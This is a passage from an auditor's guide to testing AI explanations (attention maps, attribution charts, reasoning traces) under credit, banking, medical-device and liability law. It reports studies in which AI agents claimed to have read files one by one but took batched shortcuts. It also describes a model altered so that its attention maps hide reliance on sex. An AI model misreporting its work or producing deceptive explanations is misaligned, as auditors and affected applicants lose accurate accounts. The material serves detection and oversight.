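The rule requires little else. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, although the commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender still needs to know whether each factor helped or hurt the applicant. A saliency map that shows only the strength of each factor's influence might rank a high salary at the top, and the lender would then list the salary as a reason for refusal even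 though it had helped the applicant.

#### How a lender picks the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit scoring system, in which each factor earns points and the applicant needs a minimum total. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. In one, the average comes from applicants who only just passed, and in the other from all applicants. An invented lender with a pass mark of 50 shows how the choice matters:

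| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Age of car | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 37 | 52 | 67 |

The applicant's biggest gap is 8 points, on length of residence, compared with those who just passed, and 17 points, on existing debts, compared with all applicants. The lender may put either factor first. This choice hardly matters when there are three factors and room for four reasons, but with 30 factors it could determine whether the applicant hears about a particular one.

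So even a law that requires the real reasons allows more than one correct answer. SHAP can also give more than one answer, because it compares an applicant with a reference group, and a different group can produce a different chart. An auditor should ask which group the company used and why. For example, the provider of the CV model might have compared each candidate with all applicants, although recruiters mostly care about what separated the candidate from those who got an interview.

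The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two it describes. For a traditional scorecard, an examiner can check the similarity with a spreadsheet. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so there are no points to subtract. The lender needs a post-hoc explanation method such as SHAP, and someone has to check whether its results are accurate. One check is to replace a listed factor with a typical value, run the application again and see whether the score rises. Doing the same with factors the lender didn't list would show whether it had left out a principal reason. This works less well when factors are closely related, because an applicant with a typical salary and no job may not resemble anyone in the training data.

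#### Decisions in more than one stage

Many lenders combine a model with human judgement. The commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must be those the officer considered, and a chart of the model's scoring is irrelevant. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

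An auditor can apply this rule to recruitment, although it is not legally binding there. If the CV model recommended an interview but a recruiter rejected the candidate, the model's reasoning trace does not explain the rejection. An event log would show which stage ended the application.

A lender that buys a credit score from another company also cannot just copy that company's list of the main factors behind the score as its reasons for refusing a loan, because the commentary treats the factors that lowered a score as different from the reasons for refusal. A lender may use a sample form with standard reasons, but if none of them was the real reason, ticking the closest one does not comply. Software that translates attribution charts into standard phrases can make this mistake thousands of times a day, so an auditor should check the phrases against the charts as well as the charts against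 the model.

For credit decisions made by judgement, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. This wording assumes a human decision-maker, so it fits poorly when a lender uses a language model to read applications. A reasoning trace looks like a loan officer's notes, but a lender that copied it into a refusal letter would still need evidence that the stated factors were the ones that led to the refusal.

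### What remains of Circular 2022-03

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) contains the clearest official statement about validating post-hoc explanations. The bureau concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that not understanding their own system is no defence.

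The bureau noted in the circular's first endnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", and that this might not be possible with less interpretable models. The endnote did not specify how to test the approximations or how accurate they must be.

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, so a company or consultant that still cites it as current guidance is wrong. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) also covers dozens of other documents, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list confirms the date. The bureau withdrew two related circulars the same day, one on sample forms for refusal notices and the other on algorithmic scores in hiring.

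The bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawal. It wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and it was cutting back enforcement. It also thought that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It complained that many of its past documents had gone beyond the law, but did not single out this circular. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the bureau planned to keep reviewing the documents. In the meantime, it would give low priority to pursuing companies that did not follow them.

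The Act, the regulation and the official commentary did not depend on the circular, and neither does the argument in the endnote. If the reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered, a lender that has never checked its explanation method cannot show that it complies. The commentary lets a lender choose its method, but the method must produce results similar to those of the two that the commentary describes. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits. An auditor who criticizes an untested attribution chart should cite the commentary and can mention the circular as background.

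The only report of a replacement is *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column for mortgage professionals. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 with much the same message. The number and content are so close to those of the 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two, and new guidance of this kind would be surprising given the bureau's policy since 2025. The column is not enough to rely on without the bureau's own text.

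#### Changes to credit law in 2026

The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. They removed the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it put one group at a disadvantage. They also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes concerns refusal notices.

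Removing the effects test changes what a lender might try to prove about discrimination. Suppose a model never uses an applicant's sex but marks down career breaks, which are more common among women. Under the old test, the resulting gap between women and men could itself have led to liability under Regulation B. Now a lender might argue that it needs to show only that sex played no part. An auditor should find out whether an exhibit is meant to address that gap or only the use of sex, because a paired test that changes only the applicant's sex would miss the effect of career breaks. The law may change again. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued on 29 October 2026 to challenge the removal or narrowing of three protections in the regulation, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

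Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks must also show customers all the data that the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. An attribution chart of the ten most influential factors would not meet the duty to show all the data. A log of everything that entered the model would be better evidence and is far easier to verify than a ranking of influence, though it would not show which data mattered.

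### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors' model-risk guidance is meant to stop a bank from losing money or making bad decisions because it trusted a faulty model, whereas a refusal notice protects the applicant.

The main American guidance on how banks manage models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

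SR 26-2 discusses explanations in its advice on validation, the process by which a bank checks that a model works as expected. Validation includes assessing whether the model's design makes sense. Because examining the underlying theory may be impractical for some models, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models as alternatives. A bank could therefore put an attribution chart in its validation file, but under the guidance, experts who are independent enough to be objective should critically analyze the quality of such evidence. The guidance does not require the bank to show that a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

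Another part of validation compares a model's predictions with what happened, for example whether borrowers repaid their loans. This tests the predictions well but is a poor test of the explanations, because a model can predict defaults very accurately while its attribution chart gives the wrong reasons for every one of them. An auditor who receives a bank's validation report should check whether the bank tested the predictions, the explanations or both.

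Banks often buy models from other companies, which may keep the code, data or method secret. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the design and the development data, and monitor the results. An employer that buys the CV model would benefit from following the same advice, even though the guidance does not apply to it.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the applications and writes out its reasoning. The exclusion applies only in the United States, so a bank that also operates in Canada has to consult Canada's model-risk guideline, E-23.

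The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the three regulators that supervises national banks, has since issued a broader framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for ordinary AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions among other uses. A bank may classify the risk of each use by its possible consequences, how much the bank delegates decisions to the system, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by the system's technical sophistication. The framework sets no new expectations for banks.

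NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a campaign group, objects that the framework ignores the danger of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. Banks must still comply with Regulation B, which entitles applicants to accurate reasons. The objection is stronger when applied to enforcement, because the CFPB has cut back its own work. If bank examiners don't check the reasons either, a false explanation may come to light only when an applicant sues.

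The 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which the Financial Stability Institute published for supervisors internationally, discusses policy and does not bind banks.

### Medical devices

Many medical imaging systems display a heatmap over a scan to highlight the area that supposedly led the software to suspect a disease. From August 2028, manufacturers that sell such systems in the EU will have to meet the AI Act's requirements on instructions and interpretation as well as existing medical device rules.

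How much the manufacturer has to prove depends on what it tells doctors about the heatmap. If the instructions describe the highlighted area as worth a second look, the manufacturer needs evidence that looking there helps doctors find disease. If they describe it as the reason for the software's diagnosis, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the model relied on that area, which requires the kind of test researchers have run on medical imaging models. A clinical study showing that the software detects 95% of tumours would not prove either claim, because the software could be just as accurate with the heatmap switched off.

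A doctor sees a heatmap before deciding, so it can mislead the decision in a way that the reasons in a refusal letter, written after the decision, usually do not. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung, the doctor may spend less time on the right part. Any test of the display should therefore include scans that the software gets wrong.

### Courts and product liability

An explanation may be the subject of a court dispute, as in CK's case, or one side may offer it as evidence of something else, such as why a machine failed or whether an employer discriminated. A party that offers an explanation as evidence has to establish that the model's output is reliable enough for the purpose and that the explanation reflects how the model produced that output. Evidence of the model's accuracy helps only with the first requirement.

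Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would specifically cover machine-generated evidence in American federal courts, is still a proposal. A party that wants to use an attribution chart or a reasoning trace therefore has to satisfy the existing rules, and an auditor should not describe an exhibit as meeting Rule 707.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its disclosure rules cover a claimant's access to evidence that a company holds, and its presumptions allow a court to treat something as proved unless the company disproves it. Both are important for AI because the person harmed rarely has the model or the test results.

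Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour and the patient sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer's own tests of the heatmap would probably be more informative than the heatmap from the patient's scan, however reassuring or damning that may look. A manufacturer that had never run such tests would find it hard to use the heatmap in its defence. A rejected job applicant is more likely to sue under discrimination law than product liability law, but the CV provider, like the manufacturer, should keep its test records on the assumption that the other side's expert will read them.

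### The regimes compared

| Regime | What must be true of the explanation | Who tests it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | It describes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in terms the person can understand | A data protection authority or a court | The authority or court can order the company to give a proper explanation |
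| Regulation B (US credit) | It names the principal factors that the lender actually considered or scored | The CFPB, bank supervisors or a court | The lender has broken the rules on refusal notices and risks enforcement or a lawsuit |
| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | It shows all the data that the AI used to deny the loan or account | The customer can check the data for errors | The customer can have inaccurate data corrected |
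| US model-risk guidance, SR 26-2 | No set requirement; interpretability measures are one option for validating a model | The bank's own validators, then its supervisor | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone; action is possible over unsafe practices or a breach of law |
| EU AI Act for medical devices, from August 2028 | What the instructions tell users about the explanation is correct and clear | The manufacturer, then a notified body or market surveillance authority | The authority can require changes and the manufacturer risks a fine |
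| Court proceedings, including product liability | It supports the particular fact that a party uses it to prove | The judge, with help from each side's experts | The court may exclude it or give it little weight, and the party may lose |

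## Establishing what was submitted and who produced it

After establishing what the law requires, an auditor has to find out what the provider has sent. A file labelled "reasoning traces" might contain the model's original output, another model's summary of it, or explanations that someone requested months after the decisions. The auditor can settle most of this by asking a few questions and checking the provider's records before running any technical test.

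### The four access tiers

Li and colleagues sort evidence about a model's reasoning into four access tiers by how close it is to the model's computation. Each step away from the computation can remove information and introduce distortions.

| Access tier | What it contains | What can change on the way from the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, attention patterns and other data from inside the model | |
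| II. Raw trace | The reasoning text exactly as the model generated it before its answer | The text may omit or misstate what the computation relied on |
| III. Processed trace | A summarised, filtered or compressed version of the raw trace | Doubts, changes of mind and self-corrections may disappear; the new version may seem more coherent than the original or contain unsupported claims |
| IV. User-facing explanation | The explanation in an interface or a report | Someone may reword it to make it clearer, more persuasive or more in line with company policy |

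Li and colleagues experimented only with the first two tiers, so they did not measure the losses they argue occur further down. But such a loss could easily matter in the CV case. Suppose the model's raw trace mentions a year's gap, probably for maternity leave, and states that this should not count against the candidate, but then recommends rejection because the job needs someone up to date. A summary might read, "The candidate lacks recent experience." That would fairly state the main point but omit the only reference to the candidate's sex. The provider's observation that none of its 500 traces mentions sex therefore means much less if the traces are summaries.

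The attention map uses Tier I data that someone then selected and drew. A LIME chart does not fit naturally into the scheme, so the auditor can record it as a calculation from inputs and outputs.

### What the laboratories give their customers

The CV provider may have no raw traces to submit. If its product runs on a current model hosted by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, it receives a summary at most.

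| Laboratory | What a customer can obtain | What a customer gets without asking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | No reasoning text |
| Anthropic | A summary written by a different model | No reasoning text from the newer models; a summary from some older ones |
| Google | A summary | The final output only |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason and says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary might still omit a passing remark about maternity leave. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy for GPT-5.5, and Google's *Gemini thinking* explains how to switch summaries on. Google returns one final summary if the customer waits for the whole response, but rolling summaries if the customer receives it piece by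 piece. The OpenAI and Google guides do not cover those companies' newest models, so an auditor should check the documentation for the model in question.

The access tier can also change when a provider upgrades its model. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. A provider that collected traces over several years may therefore have both full reasoning and summaries in one folder.

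An auditor can use bills and usage records to check whether a trace is complete. Laboratories charge for all the reasoning a model generates, even if the customer sees only a summary, and OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens for each response. If the record for one CV shows 1,800 reasoning tokens and the trace in the folder is 120 words long, the folder contains a summary or an extract.

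Some providers avoid summaries by telling the model to give its reasons in the answer. If the model reasoned out of sight first, those reasons are an explanation written for the user and belong in Tier IV, even though the text looks like a raw trace because it is complete and unedited. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

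A provider that needs raw traces can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Li and colleagues used such models for this reason. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* reports that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gives full access to the reasoning text.

### The date and the model version

A trace may come from the original decision, a second run on the same CV, or a later request to explain the decision. Only the first is a record of the decision. A second run may produce a different result, and a later request includes the rejection in the model's input, so the model writes a post-hoc explanation of a result it was given.

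To tell these apart, the auditor needs the time of the decision, the time the software saved the trace, and the full input, which includes the CV and the provider's standing instructions to the model. If the provider added "do not refer to personal characteristics" to the instructions in March, traces from April might not mention sex even if the decisions had not changed.

An attention map can be made after the decision, because someone with the same model and text can recompute the attention weights and get practically the same numbers. It matters more whether the map came from the model that made the decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give customers the internal weights of their hosted models, so if a provider's product runs on one of those models, the map must come from another model, perhaps a small open-weight stand-in. An auditor can discover this without technical work by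 asking which model the product uses and how the provider obtained its weights.

Even genuine internal data may have been recorded when a model reprocessed a text rather than when it generated it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues fed a model's earlier reasoning back into it and recorded the activations as it processed the text. They acknowledge that this method cannot distinguish the computation behind an answer from the computation involved in reading a trace. An auditor who receives internal data should therefore ask whether it was recorded during generation or reprocessing.

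The released version of a model may also differ from the tested one. OpenAI, for example, has let outside organisations evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their results are useful, but a company that cites them for the released model has to show that later training did not change the relevant behaviour.

When a response includes reasoning, Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The CV provider can't read this copy but should keep it, because it may help to show where a trace came from. For some accounts and models, Anthropic now returns an error if a customer sends back an encrypted block after changing the instructions or messages before it. An auditor could ask the provider to resend a saved conversation to Anthropic with one more question at the end. An error might mean that someone had edited the CV or the instructions since the original conversation.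 Getting no error would prove little unless the auditor knew that the check applied.

### Logs and a model's account of its own actions

Suppose the CV provider asks an AI agent to read all 500 traces one by one and confirm that none mentions sex. The agent replies that it has read every trace and found nothing, and the provider copies this reply into the compliance file. The reply is only the agent's account of its own work, though it could be mistaken for a record of the review. An event log, of the kind the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, would show which files the agent opened.

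Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how far such accounts can depart from the logs. In the main task, a user told an AI agent to open each file individually with a reading tool, and not to use scripts or other agents. Software recorded every tool call, and Shin planted errors in the files to check whether the agent had really read them. The study compares how often a model agreed to follow the procedure with how often the log showed that it had done so:

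$$\text{compliance gap}=\text{verbal compliance rate}-\text{actual compliance rate}$$

With the default wording, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but took a shortcut, such as summarising 50 files in one batched call, so the gap between its agreement and compliance rates was 100 percentage points.

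The full study covered 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments, and compliance varied by procedure. The models complied 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, but only 4% of the time when it was to mask personal information. When Shin removed the tools that let a model delegate the reading, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%, so removing such tools may work better than repeating the instruction. Careful record-keeping is therefore not enough to show an auditor that an agent also reads files carefully.

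Readers could not reliably tell from the agent's text what it had done. Nine people who saw the text but not the logs identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. They also barely agreed with each other, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models acting as auditors identified 40% of these sessions, and the best of them identified 60%.

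Shin goes further and argues that nobody can ever detect the gap from text alone. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *B* is the agent's behaviour, *T* its text and *J* the judgement of someone who reads only the text, then

$$I(B;J)\le I(B;T)$$

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A reader can't learn more about the behaviour than the text contains. This is true, but the text may contain quite a lot. An agent that misses every planted error has revealed something about how it read the files, and the automated auditors' partial success also suggests that the text contained clues. The theorem sets a limit on what a reader can detect without showing that the limit is zero.

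The six models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind those on sale in December 2026, so the 0% figure is a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. But even if current agents kept their promises 95% of the time, the auditor would still need the log to identify the other 5%.

A log can show that an agent opened a file but not that it took the contents into account, and a recruiter's click on "approve" does not prove that the recruiter read the CV. The provider usually controls the log, so the auditor should find out who can edit or delete entries and whether another company, such as the one that hosts the model, has a matching record.

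### Who chose the cases, the method and the layers

If the CV model has made 40,000 recommendations, the 500 traces are a little over 1% of them. If 3% of all the traces mention sex, a random sample of 500 would miss every one of them about once in four million draws. An auditor who draws the sample at random and finds none can reasonably conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.6% of all the traces mention sex. If the provider picked the 500, the auditor can't conclude this, because the provider could have removed the traces that mention sex with a single search for words like "she" and "maternity".

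A folder can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with it. Some of Anthropic's models determine whether to use reasoning for each request, and when they don't, there is no trace to save. The folder would then omit the CVs the model treated as easy, which might include those it quickly rejected.

The same questions apply to the two pictures. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would produce 1,024 sets of attention weights for every CV, and somebody looking for a set that gives the first name little weight would probably find one. An attribution chart depends on the method, its settings and, for SHAP, the comparison group. The auditor should ask what other results the provider looked at before choosing these two pictures, and ask to see them.

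### When the party explaining has an interest in the result

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such choices make post-hoc explanations unsuitable whenever the two sides want different things. They contrast this with cooperative work such as debugging, where a developer wants the most informative explanation available. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use an explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge.

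The bank can choose which explanation to give the applicant without lying, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation. Different attribution methods can disagree about the same decision, and there is no mathematical basis for deciding which is right. In a standard credit dataset with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

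Choosing the comparison group gives the provider similar freedom. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all the influence SHAP assigned from one feature to the other just by changing the comparison group. The same choice can completely hide sex discrimination. Suppose a simpler recruitment model has a field for sex and marks women down. If the provider compares a female candidate only with other women, her sex doesn't distinguish her from anyone in the group, and a common version of SHAP gives it a score of zero.

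An outsider can check an explanation only by running the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that an outsider who can run the model may as well ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly.

The argument depends on three premises of unequal strength. One is that the parties' interests conflict. The CV provider wants to pass the audit, but it also wants to avoid fines and lawsuits, and it may have to deal with the same authority for years. Bordt and colleagues note that a party which expects to keep exchanging information has a reason to be truthful. The conflict is therefore a matter of degree, but even a mild conflict can lead an honest employee with three defensible charts to submit the most flattering one.

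Another premise is that no explanation is uniquely correct. This is convincing when the question is how much each of dozens of features contributed to a decision, but less so for a narrow question the auditor can test, such as whether Maria would have been invited if her name had been Mario. The parties can also remove much of the freedom to choose between explanations by agreeing on the method, settings and comparison group before anyone sees the results. Regulation B does something similar for credit scores by describing two acceptable ways to pick the reasons for a refusal.

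The last premise, that testing the model makes the explanation redundant, is right for the CV provider's claim about sex, because a paired test is better evidence than any chart. The premise fails where the law entitles somebody to an explanation, because the auditor then has to test the explanation itself. An explanation can also suggest what to test. If the chart showed a strong negative weight for "netball", a sensible auditor would try replacing it with "football". Bordt and colleagues also accept that running the model may not reveal everything that is legally relevant.

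Their paper, written when the AI Act was still a draft, covers tabular data and explanations of single decisions. It does not cover reasoning traces, but a provider that can run the model ten times and submit the most favorable trace has the same freedom as the bank.

### Explanations from an altered model

A company can also change the model itself so that its explanations look reassuring. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether readers would notice. Their model read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician, partly on the basis of sex. Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions with the model's ordinary attention maps and judged that sex had influenced 66% of them, compared with 0% for an altered model.

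The altered model still relied on sex. It was about 96% accurate, like the original, whereas a model trained without words such as "she" and "Mr" reached only about 93%. The readers didn't become suspicious either. When asked how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, they gave the ordinary maps 3.00 out of 4 and the altered ones 2.67. The experiment had only three readers and a model that was tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages don't matter much. But it shows that such deception is possible, and that a reader can't rule it out by studying the map more carefully.

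### Letting the auditor choose

The auditor can guard against selective evidence by choosing the cases. The auditor can draw random entries from the event log and ask for the matching traces, preferably without telling the provider in advance which dates will be sampled. If the provider didn't save its traces, the auditor can submit new CVs and save the results.

The auditor should also generate the explanations, or at least specify the method and watch the provider's engineer run it. This prevents the provider from trying several methods and submitting the best-looking result. It doesn't protect against an altered model, because a map the auditor computes from that model will be just as misleading as the provider's.

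For that, the auditor needs to be able to run the model and test its decisions, for instance with paired CVs. To confirm that the model is the version customers use, the auditor can compare its identifier with recent entries in the log, or run some of the same CVs through an ordinary customer account. A provider worried about trade secrets can allow all this without handing over the model.

### What outside evaluators of the laboratories can see

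A few outsiders have read raw reasoning traces from closed models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Two laboratories have since made this kind of access more regular. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR depends on Anthropic's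 consent.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Readers of these reports need to know whether the missing material would have changed the conclusions. METR states in its report on the four companies that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a risk report by Anthropic, METR saw five passages that are missing from the public version. It tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its view, which helps readers see where they still have to trust METR.

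These arrangements are of little direct use to the CV provider's auditor, who has no right to the laboratory's raw traces. The provider may cite an evaluator's report on the underlying model, but such reports usually concern dangerous abilities or behaviour and would not show how the finished product treats women who apply for jobs.

### Questions for the provider

An auditor can send these questions before the first meeting. "We don't know" is a useful answer to any of them and belongs in the finding.

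| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Is each trace raw, summarised or rewritten for users, and who or what processed it? | The settings of the request and the number of reasoning tokens for each response |
| Which model and version produced each exhibit, and is it the version on sale? | Version identifiers from the event log |
| Does the trace come from the original decision, a second run or a later request for reasons? | Times of the decision and of the trace, with the full input and standing instructions |
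| How did you obtain the internal weights for the attention map? | The name of the model and proof that the product uses it |
| Does any statement in the file rest on an AI agent's account of its own work? | The log of the agent's tool calls |
| Who can change or delete the logs? | A list of people with that access, and any matching record held by another company |
| How many decisions did you choose from, and how did you choose? | The complete list of decisions and the written selection rule |
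| Which other methods, settings, comparison groups, layers and heads did you try? | All the results, including the ones you left out |
| Has anyone trained or adjusted the model to change how its explanations look? | Training records and a signed statement |
| May we choose new cases, generate the explanations ourselves and run paired tests on the version in use? | Written terms of access |
| Can you remove anything from our report or delay it? | The contract clause, and permission to state that a redaction or delay took place |

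## Testing an attention map

Once the provider has named the model, layer and head that produced its attention map, the auditor can test whether the shading matches what influenced the recommendation. Two small calculations show why the two may differ.

Suppose an attention layer combines three tokens from a CV, "engineer", "Maria" and "hockey". The vectors that the model has computed for them so far, known as hidden states, normally have thousands of entries, but here each is a single number: 0.80, 0.79 and 0.81. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the layer's output is

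$$0.8\times0.80+0.1\times0.79+0.1\times0.81=0.800$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.807. One map is dark over "engineer" and the other over "hockey", but the rest of the model receives almost the same number in both cases. Hidden states can become this similar because earlier layers mix information from the surrounding text into each token.

The other calculation multiplies each word's attention weight by the length of its vector to find the size of its contribution to the output. Suppose "engineer" has a weight of 0.95 and a vector of length 0.5, while "Maria" has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 20. "Engineer" contributes 0.475 and "Maria" contributes 1.0, about twice as much, even though the map is almost white over "Maria".

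Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, an early transformer. They multiplied each attention weight α by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert=\alpha\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the layer's final matrix multiplication. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT gave large attention weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage, but their *f*(*x*) vectors were so short that they contributed little. Separators with higher weights tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), while the correlation for ordinary words was only −0.06.

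The gap in the "Maria" example is exaggerated. In BERT, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average for their head, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. Redrawing the map with weight times length is still an easy improvement for anyone with access to the model's internals. The redrawn map shows what enters one layer's output, but not what later layers do with it.

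### The debate of 2019

Most of the direct evidence on whether attention explains a decision comes from a debate in 2019. The models tested were small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary, with an attention layer just before the answer. These models are now outdated, but an auditor can still use the tests.

#### Do the weights agree with other measures?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, started from the premise that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention map should change the prediction.

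They tested the first expectation on film reviews, tweets, news, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, the measure behind early saliency maps. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

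The average tau for each dataset and class ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in the recurrent models and from 0.48 to 0.84 in simpler models, which process each word separately and then average the results. Agreement is probably lower in the recurrent models because they blend other words into each hidden state, so a weight on the position of "hockey" also reflects other words. Measuring importance by deleting words one at a time, instead of using gradients, gave similarly weak agreement with attention in the recurrent models.

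Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledged that nobody can say how high the correlation should be. Noise from many irrelevant words in a text might also have lowered it. But noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either on all but one dataset.

#### Does a different map change the prediction?

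To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and kept the rest of the model the same. The prediction often barely changed, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. Diabetes was an exception. When a model had labelled a patient as diabetic, shuffling changed its output a lot, probably because a few words in the discharge summary were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

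They also searched for the map that differed most from the original while keeping the prediction almost the same, within 0.01 for most tasks. In one negative film review, the original map gave the most weight to "waste", and the alternative gave the most weight to "was". The model's output was 0.01, a confident negative, with either map. Anyone shown only the alternative could have concluded that the model disliked the film because of the word "was".

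Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion drawn from the alternative maps. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten them separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternative maps. The existence of such maps was also unsurprising, because the average film review had 179 weights and the model combined them into a single number.

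A second explanation also does not make the first one false. If a job requires a degree and a driving licence and a candidate has neither, lacking either one is sufficient reason for rejection. A map could likewise show one good reason among several, but a candidate who is given it as the only explanation may still be misled.

#### Better tests of the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the model intact or train a new one. The simplest gives every word the same attention weight and retrains the model. If the retrained model performs just as well, the learned weights contributed little to performance, so there is little point in mapping them.

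They also used attention weights to guide a simpler model that looks at each word by itself. Weights that mark useful words should help it. For comparison, they supplied weights from an adversary, a model that they had trained to copy the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. For each text, the adversary minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

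The first term measures the difference between the two models' predictions, and the second measures the difference between their maps. A larger λ puts more weight on changing the map. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect model.

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simpler model with the original weights | Simpler model with the adversary's weights |
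|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SST (sentiment of short texts) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
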